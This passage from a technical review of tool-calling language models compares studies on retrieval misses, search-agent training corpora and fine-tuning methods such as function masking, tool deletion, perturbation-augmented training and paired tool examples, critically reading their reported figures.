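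|---|---|
| Right document, right call | 475 |
| Right document, wrong call | 45 |
| Wrong document, wrong call | 480 |

Retrieval misses account for 480 of the 525 errors. A perfect retriever would fix only 438 of those 480, because the model would still get about 9% of them wrong. The 438 figure is therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for a better retriever.

Both assumptions are rough. Retrievers may do best on requests that are also easy for the model, and a model can be right without the document. A better method is to record whether the right item was in the prompt. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, did this by building a one-step task for each tool. The retriever returned the right tool 92.43% of the time, and Qwen3-8B made no invalid calls. The researchers concluded that most of this model's failures on the full tasks came from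 planning, not retrieval.

Misses add up over a long task, though. If a task needs five tools and the retriever finds each one 92.43% of the time, it finds all five only 67% of the time, assuming the misses are independent and the model never searches again. Retrieval misses could therefore still explain a fair share of the failures.

### Unfamiliar APIs and missing functions

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, tested a caller and a retriever together on tools that neither had seen. They made the caller, ToolLLaMA, by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on 126,486 worked solutions that used real web APIs, and trained a small retriever on requests for the same APIs. The test had new requests for familiar tools, new tools in familiar categories (such as sport or finance), and tools from new categories. A ChatGPT-based judge decided whether each attempt succeeded, and the figures are the percentage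 that passed.

| Type of request | What was new | Right APIs supplied | Retriever's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | The request | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| One tool | The tool | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| One tool | The category | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| Several tools, same category | The request | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| Several tools, same category | The category | 77.0 | 68.5 |
| Several tools, same collection | The request | 66.0 | 65.0 |
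| Average | | 66.7 | 67.3 |

On average, ToolLLaMA scored no lower with retrieved APIs than with the right ones. Qin and colleagues explain that the retriever often found better substitutes, which the judge could accept. But while retrieval helped with new tools in familiar categories, it lowered the score in both tests with new categories, by 8.5 points in one of them. With the right APIs supplied, ToolLLaMA did as well on new categories as on familiar ones, so the retriever was probably the weak point.

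A second test supports this. When given the right document, ToolLLaMA scored 88.80% on the HuggingFace part of Gorilla's benchmark, which was new to it. This was close to Gorilla's 89.27% in the same comparison. With its own retriever, ToolLLaMA scored 16.77%.

In *SCIAGENT*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2024) withheld the most useful tools. They fine-tuned models to solve science problems with retrieved Python functions, such as one for Coulomb's law. The models could also write their own code, so a missing function made a problem harder but not impossible. Many of the functions came from the test questions, so the researchers could block only the functions derived from each question.

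| Functions available | 7B model (%) | 13B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full toolset | 32.2 | 35.7 |
| Directly relevant functions withheld | 18.8 | 24.6 |
| Only functions from unrelated maths problems | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| Best competing model, no functions | 18.1 | 20.0 |

Without the relevant functions, the fine-tuned 7B model did about as well as the best competing model that had no functions. But the competing model was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how the 7B model would score with no functions.

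Ma and colleagues also varied how often the three functions given to the model included the right one. Accuracy rose with this rate but reached only about 40% even when the right function was always included. In contrast, most of Gorilla's errors came from retrieval. Gorilla only had to copy a line of code from a document, whereas a physics problem still takes several steps of reasoning after the model has found the formula.

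### Swapping retrievers under the same caller

General-purpose search models are poor at finding tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested them on 7,615 requests over a pool of 43,215 tools. Given only the request, the best embedding model put every needed tool in its top ten 32% of the time. One reason is that requests and tool descriptions share few words. They scored 0.06 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 0.27 for the queries and documents in a general retrieval benchmark.

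The researchers then changed the retriever but not the callers. On the single-tool requests from *ToolLLM*'s benchmark, GPT-3.5 passed 62.0% with the tools that the benchmark's creators had selected and 50.6% with tools from a general retriever. After Shi and colleagues trained the retrievers on more than 200,000 tool requests, pass rates rose for both GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned ToolLLaMA, by 10% to 20% overall. Neither caller needed retraining, so a better retriever may be the easiest fix for a developer whose tool catalogue has grown.

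*ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares supplied tools with retrieved ones. Its system is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SFT and GRPO to search for tools, repeatedly if necessary, before calling them. ToolGen, another fine-tuned model, generates tool names from memory. The figures are pass rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-5.

| Caller | Right tools supplied | Tools found by retrieval |
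|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| ToolGen (7B) | 39.7 | 34.4 |
| ToolOmni | 54.7 | 54.1 |

GPT-3.5 lost more than ten points and the fine-tuned ToolLLaMA lost none. The table compares two different models, not one model before and after training, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuning protects a model from an imperfect retriever. ToolLLaMA and its retriever also come from the same project and learned from related data, so they may suit each other unusually well. When Huang and colleagues added up to 15 related but wrong tools to the hardest requests, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell from 39.3% to 20.5%. ToolOmni's score dipped and then recovered to 58.2%, which the researchers attribute to the model finding usable substitutes among the added tools.

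Most retrievers choose tools once, at the start. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (Patel, Belli and colleagues, 2025) describes a retriever that chooses again before every call. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a summary of a PDF added to a note and the PDF emailed to a professor. After the model has selected `open_file` and `summarize_pdf`, a retriever that uses only the request returns those two tools again. The dynamic retriever also uses the calls so far, and returns tools for editing the note, looking up the address and writing the email.

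The more accurate of the two versions is a small classifier trained on example tasks. It gives each tool a probability based on the request q and the earlier calls f₀, …, f₍ₜ₋₁₎, and keeps every tool above a threshold α. The model sees only the tools that remain. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, on two sets of everyday tasks:

| How the tools were chosen | TinyAgent: next tool right | TinyAgent: whole task right | DailyLife: next tool right | DailyLife: whole task right |
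|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retriever, all tools shown | 59.6 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 13.5 |
| From the last call only | 62.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 | 19.3 |
| From the request only | 52.2 | 9.0 | 60.4 | 19.3 |
| Dynamic, clustering version | 68.1 | 14.4 | 64.7 | 27.9 |
| Dynamic, classifier version | 80.7 | 16.9 | 89.0 | 31.8 |

On DailyLife, three of the four retrievers made the model much worse at choosing the next tool than when it was given the whole list of tools. All four still raised the share of tasks it completed, so single-step accuracy predicts task completion poorly here. A task fails if any tool or argument is wrong, and even the best completion rate is below 32%.

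The classifier has one output for each tool it learned, so it can't propose a new tool until someone retrains it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that such retrieval methods fail when the tool names or the order of calls are entirely new, and suggest showing the model every tool when the retriever's confidence is low. *LoSemB* (2025), which proposes a retriever for unseen tools, likewise identifies the shift between familiar and new tools as a main difficulty. Fine-tuning the retriever may therefore move the problem of outdated training from the caller to the retriever.

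### Training with distractor documents

RAFT, a method published in 2024, trains a model to answer questions when the search results include irrelevant documents. Each training example has a question, several documents, and an answer whose reasoning quotes the relevant passage. In some examples, the document containing the answer appears among irrelevant ones. In the rest, every document is irrelevant, but the model is still trained to give the correct answer.

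For the question about Cook, an example of the first type would include passages on both Whitby and Staithes, and the model would learn to use the right one. If the Whitby passage is missing, the model can reproduce the answer only by storing it in its weights. That may help when a retriever misses a document but could hurt once the facts change, because the model has learned to answer without evidence.

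Leaving out the right item seems riskier in reinforcement learning than in RAFT. Huang and colleagues normally trained ToolOmni to make calls only after searches that found every tool a request needed. When they also included failed searches, its pass rate fell from 52.5% to 38.5%. The difference may arise because RAFT gives the model a correct answer to imitate, whereas an RL model without the right tool can learn only from its own attempts, most of which will fail. However, the two methods also deal with different tasks.

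### Changing the search engine

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) followed up their work on Search-R1 in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, training agents with different search engines. Some agents searched with E5, a retriever that compares embeddings, some with BM25, and some received random text whatever they searched for. The agents given random text learned to stop searching. Those with BM25 searched often but inefficiently, and those with E5 trained more steadily.

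The researchers then tested trained agents with BM25, E5 and Google. The agents generally coped with an unfamiliar engine, and better engines led to better answers whichever one the agent had trained with. Switching to a better search engine can therefore raise accuracy without retraining. But an agent that has learned not to search would presumably gain little from the switch.

Two studies moved agents from a closed training environment to the live web. *SAGE* (2026) trained agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then gave them Google Search, with three snippets per query. It reports effective transfer, with smaller gains on specialised scientific questions. *SearchGym* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in a simulated search environment. On two web-research benchmarks, it beat ASearcher, an agent trained on the real web, by 3.89 and 17.00 percentage points. These results are encouraging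 for developers who can't afford millions of live searches, but neither study isolates the effect of changing the search engine, because *SAGE* also changed the kind of question between training and test, and the two agents in the *SearchGym* comparison had different training data.

Comparing agents across papers can't replace a controlled swap of the retriever or source, because the agents' search setups can differ. According to *ORBIT* (2026), R1-Searcher used one copy of Wikipedia and read eight documents per search, while DeepResearcher trained with live web search. *Agentic-R* (2026) trains the agent and its retriever in turns, each on the other's output. Such a pair may work well together, but its score gives little indication of how the agent would do with a different retriever.

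### Changing the documents

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's training method the same and changed only the corpus. Many search agents train on Wiki-18, a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. They found that it lacks 295,331 documents that three popular question sets cite as evidence. They completed the corpus by adding these documents, trained agents on each version with four RL methods, and scored them by exact match with the reference answer.

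Agents trained on the incomplete corpus scored 2 to 6 points lower than those trained on the complete one under the same test conditions, a larger difference than the choice of RL method usually made. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, no search of Wiki-18 could find the evidence. Search-R1 answered 866 of these correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. GRPO learns from such differences, so training rewarded the agent for lucky guesses or good memory.

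When Zhao and colleagues removed all 3,321 unanswerable questions and trained again, the choice of corpus changed the scores by about a point or less. This confirms that the unanswerable questions caused the loss, but not that rewarding guesses on them was the reason. With the complete corpus, Search-R1 averaged 49.49 after training on all 9,000 questions and 46.09 after training on only the answerable ones, so much of the loss may come from wasting over a third of the training questions.

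The incomplete corpus also hid differences between the RL methods. When the researchers both trained and tested the agents on Wiki-18, the four methods scored almost the same, and Search-R1 fell from first place to third. Rankings from papers that use Wiki-18 may therefore not hold with a fuller corpus.

Such comparisons also have to keep the prompt format fixed. With the same base model and RL method, replacing the model's usual tool-call format with Search-R1's own tags lowered the average from 49.49 to 42.40, a bigger change than switching the training corpus made.

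The error split needs care with search agents because a₀ is clearly not zero for them. During training, Search-R1 answered 831 of the 3,321 unanswerable questions correctly in every attempt, so it could get at least a quarter of them right without the full evidence. Suppose an agent answers half of all questions correctly and retrieves the right documents for 60% of them. If a₀ is 0, its accuracy with the right documents is 0.50/0.60, or 83%. If a₀ is 0.25, it is (0.50 − 0.10)/0.60, or 67%, and twice as many errors happen with the evidence in the prompt.

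Training can improve an agent's answers without improving its searches. On another 2,000 questions with known evidence, the trained Search-R1 agent retrieved 37.23% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.73% for the same model before training. Of the four methods, only GiGPO, which also gives credit for individual search steps, improved on the untrained model, raising the share retrieved from 40.00% to 49.58%.

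## Training data that hides names, removes the right tool or adds errors

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few of the changes that tools later go through. A tool keeps the same name in every example, the right tool is usually in the candidate set, and the recorded calls succeed. Several teams have kept SFT but altered the examples by replacing names with random strings, deleting the tool that a request needs, or inserting errors into records of successful tasks.

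### Replacing names with random strings

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, introduced function masking to make small models for phones less dependent on familiar names. Before training, a program replaces the names of tools and arguments with random strings of about 5 to 15 letters and digits. It makes the same replacements in the correct call and leaves the descriptions readable. This is how it might change an example with the tide tool, with the schema first and the correct call second:

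```json
{"name": "get_tide_times",
 "description": "Times of high and low water at a port on a given day.",
 "parameters": {"port": {"description": "Name of the port"},
                "date": {"description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD"}}}

{"name": "get_tide_times", "arguments": {"port": "Whitby", "date": "2026-12-12"}}
```

After masking, the same example becomes:

```json
{"name": "k7RtQx2Lw",
 "description": "Times of high and low water at a port on a given day.",
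 "parameters": {"Zp4mVa": {"description": "Name of the port"},
                "u9BnEo3c": {"description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD"}}}

{"name": "k7RtQx2Lw", "arguments": {"Zp4mVa": "Whitby", "u9BnEo3c": "2026-12-12"}}
```

When training examples mask the tool names, memorizing `get_tide_times` doesn't help a model. It has to find the right tool by its description and copy the name from the prompt. The Hammer models were trained with a third of the examples masked and the rest unchanged.

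The idea came from uneven benchmark scores. The final version of the paper, *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* (2025), compares three specialist models on five benchmarks:

| Model | BFCL | API-Bank | Seal-Tools | Tool-Alpaca | Nexus Raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2 (7B) | 79.1 | 62.5 | 91.1 | 51.3 | 68.4 |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 76.6 | 68.5 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
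| xLAM-7B | 79.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 |

xLAM-7B, a Salesforce model, has the best score on three benchmarks and the worst on the other two. Lin and colleagues attribute such swings largely to names, arguing that a model does well when a benchmark's naming style resembles its training data.

Their own error counts suggest that the number of arguments mattered at least as much as unfamiliar names, which may also have contributed. xLAM-7B got 98 of the 318 Nexus Raven requests right, and 186 of its 220 failures were refusals to call any tool. It refused 117 of the 141 requests whose correct call had five or more arguments.

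A more direct test masks the names in the benchmark. These are the numbers of correct answers on 294 Seal-Tools requests:

| Names masked in the test | xLAM | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 228 |
| Tools | 174 | 213 |
| Arguments | 148 | 213 |
| Both | 133 | 212 |

With all names masked, xLAM lost 54 correct answers and Hammer lost 16. Of xLAM's 54 additional failures, 33 were refusals. xLAM relied more on argument names than on tool names. The paper presents these as results for xLAM-1B and Hammer-1.5B, but the unmasked counts are identical to those it gives elsewhere for the 7B versions, so the whole table may describe the larger models.

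The two models also differ in base model and training data, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of masking. A closer comparison uses Qwen models that Lin and colleagues trained on the public xLAM examples without masking. The figures are average F1 scores for choosing the right tool and arguments on the four benchmarks other than BFCL, with API-Bank's two levels counted separately.

| Base model | Untrained | xLAM examples, unmasked | Hammer |
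|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.8 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7 | 64.7 | 66.2 |

Ordinary training produced about nine-tenths of the improvement. Hammer's changes added 1.5 to 2.4 points, and part of that may come from its extra no-call examples, described below. But these benchmarks didn't mask names, so the comparison doesn't test masking where it should help most. The paper gives no masked-name scores for the Qwen models trained without masking.

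To find out how much masking to use, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. More masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, which has different tools. Masking would therefore be a disadvantage for a developer whose tools never change, though the disadvantage may shrink with longer training, since these models went through the data only once.

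Masking also depends on good descriptions. If a tool's description is nearly empty, hiding its name removes most of the information about what it does. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why Hammer scored within 2 points of unmasked training at every size on Tool-Alpaca, where descriptions are very short.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried a milder change. In a third of their office-assistant records, they renamed the 18 tools using one of two sets of synonyms. They also wrote into each description whether the tool changes anything and whether the change can be undone. They wanted the model to decide whether to ask for confirmation based on a tool's effects instead of its name. Confirmation on unfamiliar shopping tools improved only a little. With two sets of synonyms, each tool has only three names, which a model could memorise much more easily than random strings.

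### Removing the right tool

Function masking doesn't teach a model when to make no call, because every example in the xLAM collection needs one. To add this, Lin and colleagues took 7,500 of the examples, deleted the right tool from the candidate set, and replaced the correct call with an empty list. In terms of the tide tool:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Request | High water at Whitby on 12 December 2026 | The same |
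| Candidate set | `get_tide_times`, `get_sea_temperature` | `get_sea_temperature` |
| Correct output | A call to `get_tide_times` | `[]` |

With the new examples, Hammer-7B declined 745 (67%) of the 1,115 requests that no tool fitted, up from 16 without them. It also wrongly refused 35 of nearly 2,500 requests that had a suitable tool, up from zero. That looks like a good trade-off, though these counts show only whether the model made a call, not whether the call was correct.

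Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with this one. Qwen2-7B, trained on the original xLAM examples without masking, scored 76.8% on BFCL's irrelevance items, above Hammer-7B's 72.9%. By the paper's description, that model had no added no-call examples either, so one would expect it to call a tool for almost any request. At the two smaller sizes, Hammer scored about 10 points higher than the unmasked version. The paper doesn't explain why the unmasked model did better at 7B.

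Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on 10,000 examples and varied the share of no-call examples, in which the right tool had been removed. As the share rose, the model got better at declining and worse at calling. Overall accuracy on BFCL was highest at about 10%, and they used this result to settle on 7,500 no-call examples. The best share depends on how a benchmark weights the two abilities, and the researchers offer theirs only as a reference point for other models and datasets.

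Deleting a tool automatically can also create wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the current weather in Sydney. The right tool fetches weather updates for a city, but the candidate set also has a tool for hourly forecasts at a named location. If a program deleted the first tool, the second could still give a useful answer, but the label would tell the model not to make a call. A model trained on many such labels could learn to reject adequate substitutes.

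Kovalenko and Redchych selected the near-miss examples, in which the available tools match the topic but can't do the job, more carefully. They had the model answer each example before fine-tuning and kept only those it declined, using its reply as the correct answer. This removes many doubtful cases but also limits the examples to refusals the model could already make, so the training may preserve this skill more than extend it.

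They also tested deletion by itself, removing the necessary tool from 299 of their 2,987 office tasks and making the correct reply a short message that named the missing capability. The near misses taught the model to decline requests unrelated to its tools, which BFCL's irrelevance items test, but deletion did not. The researchers conclude that a model learns to respond to the particular cue in its examples rather than learning to decline in general. Hammer's deletions may have transferred better because they came from a broad public collection, whereas the office tasks had only 18 tools.

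Training can also penalise bad responses directly. Kovalenko and Redchych paired good and bad replies to the same conversation, such as a correct call and a stock refusal. One method, called unlikelihood training, adds this loss:

L = −(1/|S|) Σ log(1 − p(y_t))

S is the part of the bad reply to suppress, the sum runs over its tokens, and p(y_t) is the probability the model gives to token y_t given everything before it. The loss grows as the bad reply becomes more likely. Neither this method nor two alternatives beat 300 more steps of ordinary SFT on any held-out test. In this experiment, good examples seem to have mattered more than penalties for teaching a model when to call a tool.

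### Adding errors to successful records

A request with no suitable tool is a problem that the model can recognise before it makes a call. Other problems appear only in a tool's result. Lv and colleagues traced many of their SFT model's failures to training records in which every call worked, and changed those records with a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT). The training mixture is

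D_PAFT = (1 − α)·D_clean ∪ α·G(D_clean)

where D_clean is the set of successful records, G is the program that alters them, and α is the altered share, normally 0.3. The table applies the three kinds of alteration to a record that uses the tide tool.

| Record | What happens |
|---|---|
| Original | The model calls `get_tide_times`, receives the times and answers |
| Feedback error | The first call returns a notice to use `get_tide_table`; the model calls that tool, receives the times and answers |
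| Unrecoverable error | The call returns a fatal error and no other tool can help; the model reports that it can't find the times |
| Reworded tool | The schema now has `fetch_tide_times` and a paraphrased description; the model calls the tool by its new name |

In the first two altered records, the error comes partway through the task, and the model learns to imitate the response to it. Changing only the user's request would not give the model practice in responding to errors during a task.

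Lv and colleagues scored PAFT on four of their sandbox tests: a familiar tool whose description now rules out its old use (the trap), an error that names a replacement tool, a reversed order of lookups, and a fatal error with no workaround. The first three columns show the percentage change in accuracy relative to unaltered tasks. The last shows the percentage of impossible tasks that the model refused.

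| Training | Trap | Replacement named | Reversed order | Refused after fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3 |
| PAFT, 200 steps | +28.6 | +26.5 | +22.7 | 99.3 |
| SFT, 400 steps | −53.9 | −45.4 | −32.5 | 0.0 |
| PAFT, 400 steps | +5.6 | +4.9 | −2.8 | 97.8 |
| SFT, 600 steps | −51.3 | −46.4 | −33.0 | 0.1 |
| PAFT, 600 steps | −2.5 | −2.9 | −10.7 | 99.6 |
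| SFT, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| PAFT, 800 steps | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

PAFT did far better than SFT at every stage, but its positive figures at 200 steps need explaining, because a trap should not make tasks easier. The paper doesn't report PAFT's accuracy on unaltered tasks, and the baseline is most likely the ordinary SFT model at the same step. If so, PAFT's accuracy on the trap was about 84%, 85%, 80% and 79% at the four stages, and the percentages fall from +28.6 to −4.1 mainly because the SFT baseline rose from 65.6% to 82.3%. Lv and colleagues say the early gains suggest that PAFT can prevent overfitting before it starts, but much of the apparent gain probably comes from the weak baseline.

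The same reading gives a recovery of 0.92 on the trap at 800 steps and 0.88 when the error named a replacement. The 0.88 is less certain because the summary's SFT losses for that test don't match those in the paper's appendix. For the 800-step SFT model, the summary gives a 45.3% loss of accuracy, while the appendix gives losses of 21% to 41%, depending on the tool.

As noted earlier, the SFT figures in the reversed-order column are those for the medical tasks, which rename all twelve tools but keep the original order. If the PAFT figures in that column also come from the medical tasks, the paper doesn't show whether PAFT helps when tools have to run in a new order.

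### Which alteration repairs which failure

Lv and colleagues then trained models with one kind of alteration at a time, again altering 30% of the records. They trained all the models below for 800 steps.

| Alteration | Trap | Replacement named | "Reversed order" | Refused after fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Feedback errors | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
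| Unrecoverable errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Each alteration mainly repaired the failure it resembles. Training on feedback errors nearly eliminated the loss when a message named a replacement tool, but did almost nothing to improve refusal. A model can evidently learn to work around an error without learning to stop when no workaround exists. The trap is a partial exception, since all three alterations reduced that loss and combining them worked better than using any one alone.

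Training on reworded tools also reduced the loss in the "reversed order" column from 28.0% to 10.6%. This adds to the suspicion that the column is mislabeled. New names in training would help with the medical tasks, where every tool has a new name, but it isn't obvious why they would teach a model to plan in a different order.

The reworded-tool run isolates the effect of changing names better than Hammer's comparison with xLAM, because the base model and the underlying records stay the same. The run used readable synonyms and small edits rather than random strings. The paper doesn't report how PAFT performs when tools have random names, so its results don't show which kind of renaming works better.

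The share of records altered mattered less than how they were altered. With 20% of the records altered, the model refused 90.4% of impossible tasks and lost more accuracy on the other tests. Raising the share from 30% to 40% slightly worsened all four results. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many altered records dilute the practice on ordinary tasks. The differences between 30% and 40% are small and could also be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

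### Whether refusals spread to solvable tasks

A model that refused everything would score 100% on the fatal-error test, so the rise from 0.2% to 99.6% is an improvement only if the model still attempts tasks it can do. The paper doesn't report how often PAFT models refuse solvable tasks.

The other tests put an upper limit on the refusal rate, because every trap task has an answer and a refusal counts as an error. If PAFT's accuracy on the trap was about 79%, the model refused at most about 21% of those tasks, and ordinary mistakes probably account for many of the errors. The method therefore did not cause refusals on the scale that Kovalenko and Redchych saw after training on stock refusals. These results can't rule out a refusal rate of 5% or 10%, which would still matter to users.

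The best check for whether a model has learned to refuse whenever a tool returns an "unavailable" message would be the sandbox test in which the model has to find a spare tool that can do the job. A model with that habit would do badly on this test, even though it would do well on the fatal-error test. The paper gives no PAFT score for it. PAFT did do well when the error named a replacement, so the model doesn't refuse after every failed call.

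### Adding a better tool to the list

A new tool may also suit a familiar request better than the old one. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) prepares models for this with pairs of training examples. Both examples in a pair have the same request, but a more useful tool is available in the second.

One example from He and colleagues asks for the coordinates of the Sydney Opera House. At first no available tool is useful, so the model should choose `generate_response`, a built-in option that lets it answer by itself. When a search engine is added, the model should call it. When a dedicated location finder is added too, the model should switch to that. The researchers call the first change zero-to-one and the second weak-to-strong. A model that had learned to link the request to one tool would get at least one example in each before-and-after pair wrong.

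The training data started with 800 requests that each need one tool. GPT-4o then wrote weaker tools and new requests to go with them, which gave 33,286 training examples. The model first ranks the candidate tools, then writes a call to the top one. The table shows how often each model selected the right tool, as a percentage.

| Model | Untrained | Original examples | One example from each pair | Full pairs |
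|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 | 31.6 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 24.2 | 55.5 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 | 18.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 90.2 |

GPT-4o scored 75.9% without any training on the task. Every model did best when trained on full pairs, but this version also had more examples than the single-example version, so the benefit doesn't come from pairing alone. Mistral-7B did worse after training on the original examples than before any training, which is another example of case B.

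The advantage was much larger for familiar requests than for new ones. When the request had appeared in training but the right tool had not, full pairs beat the strongest alternative by an average of 18.4 points. When both were new, the advantage was only 2.8 points. GenTool therefore seems most useful for teaching a model to reconsider which tool to use for a request it has seen before. That helps a company whose customers keep asking the same things while its tools improve, but it helps less with a new line of business.

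Both kinds of pair were necessary. Llama-3.1-8B selected the right tool 71.0% of the time after training on zero-to-one pairs alone and 63.4% after training on weak-to-strong pairs alone. It learned more about arguments from the weak-to-strong pairs, and more about recognizing when no tool would help from the zero-to-one pairs. Removing the ranking step lowered tool-selection accuracy by 6.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.9 points for Mistral-7B.

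He and colleagues also trained models on only the examples related to the test requests and tools. Mistral-7B's score fell to 11.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's to 17.1%, well below their untrained scores. The researchers take this as evidence of memorisation. Many of those examples show a test request at an earlier stage, when the model had no useful tool or only a weak one. A model that memorised the answer from that stage would repeat it even after a better tool was added. The same could happen to a model trained on today's tool list if the list is extended later.

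More examples of similar tools did not always help either. For tools absent from training, accuracy rose from 82% with no related examples to a peak of 98%, then fell to about 84% for tools with the most. He and colleagues suggest that too many near-duplicates make the model overfit. They grouped existing test tools by number of related examples rather than varying that number for each tool, so the groups may also differ in difficulty.

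### How closely the training changes match the tests

Lv and colleagues say they generated the PAFT alterations automatically, without knowledge of the specific variations in the test. This should prevent the model from memorising exact test messages, but the kinds of change in training and testing still overlap. The paper gives two examples of feedback errors, a notice to use another tool and a notice that a value is out of date, and its tests include both. The unrecoverable errors in training match the definition of the fatal-error test. GenTool's tests also come from the same GPT-4o pipeline as its training data, even when the individual tools are new.

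The trap is better evidence of transfer because it keeps a tool's name and changes its function, whereas the reworded training records rename tools without changing what they do. But the correct tool in the trap is named with a synonym of the old name, so training on synonyms may have helped the model find it.

The runs with one alteration at a time are the best guide to unanticipated changes, because they test each model on failures that its training didn't target. Assuming every run has the same baseline, training on feedback errors recovered 0.40 of the loss on the trap, and training on reworded tools recovered 0.25 of the loss when an error named a replacement. Training on unrecoverable errors recovered about 0.2 on each of those tests. In the "reversed order" column, training on feedback errors recovered almost nothing, and training on unrecoverable errors slightly increased the loss.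 Training that targeted the tested failure recovered between 0.62 and 0.93 of the loss.

On benchmarks built by other teams, Hammer scored only a couple of points higher than a model given ordinary training on the same public examples. Those benchmarks mostly use new tools with readable names, so they do little to test the weakness that masking addresses. To learn how a model will handle an unexpected change, a developer could leave one kind of change out of the training data entirely and test on it.

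## Training by trial and reward on varied interfaces

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and with GRPO, using the schema variants from their test of finished models. They left some kinds of interface change out of the training data and then tested on them. Both methods fixed the failures caused by the kinds of change in the training data, but neither helped much with the kinds left out. Two other methods train a model to try out unfamiliar tools and learn from the results, which might in principle help with any change.

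### One schema or seven

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 requests from eight of their twelve synthetic domains and kept the other four for testing. In one condition, every request came with the native schema. In the other, the requests rotated through seven schemas, including the native one, full merging, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery.

For SFT, a program wrote the correct calls in each schema, and the model was trained with LoRA to imitate them. For GRPO, the model made eight attempts at each request. The reward increased for exact success and for each correct action, and decreased for unnecessary actions and protocol violations.

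The researchers also tried two methods that need no training. One adds a sentence to the prompt explaining how to write calls in the current variant. The other, constrained decoding, blocks any token that would make the model's first call invalid under the schema. The table gives the success rate before training and with each method. The SFT and RL figures are averages over three runs.

| Schema | Untrained | Instruction | Decoding | SFT, native | SFT, mixed | RL, native | RL, mixed |
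|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.77 | n/a | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Fully merged | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| One tool per class | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| No descriptions | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Transaction | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Reference resolution | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
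| Schema discovery | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Merging all the tools lowers the untrained model's score from 0.77 to 0.36, a drop of 0.41. Native-only RL raises the merged-tool score by 0.11, recovering 0.27 of the drop, and mixed RL raises it by 0.43, a recovery of 1.05. The second figure exceeds 1 because mixed RL also made the model better at the tasks themselves, raising its native score to 0.81. Its score with merged tools is 0.79, which leaves a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.35 after native-only RL. More practice at calling tools evidently helps little with merged tools when training doesn't include them.

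### What one sentence can do

For merged tools, a one-sentence instruction alone gives a recovery of 0.68. It tells the model to set `operation` to the operation it needs and explains how to write the argument keys. For schema discovery, an instruction to look up a class's methods first and use only the names returned gives 0.64. Both instructions take far fewer resources than training, and a developer who has just changed an interface knows what to write.

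The transaction instruction is just as explicit, yet it adds only 0.06. The model must open a transaction, copy the handle into every later call and confirm at the end, and knowing the rule does not seem to be enough to keep this up over a dozen calls. The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. The schema-discovery sentence adds about 45 points for other models that follow it and almost nothing for the rest.

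Constrained decoding mainly helps with merged tools, where the usual error is to call a tool by its old name. It raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the fully merged schema from 0.07 to 0.74 and Gemma-4-12B's from 0.00 to 0.50. But it lowered the newer Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12 points, so it isn't a safe default.

### Why SFT costs accuracy elsewhere

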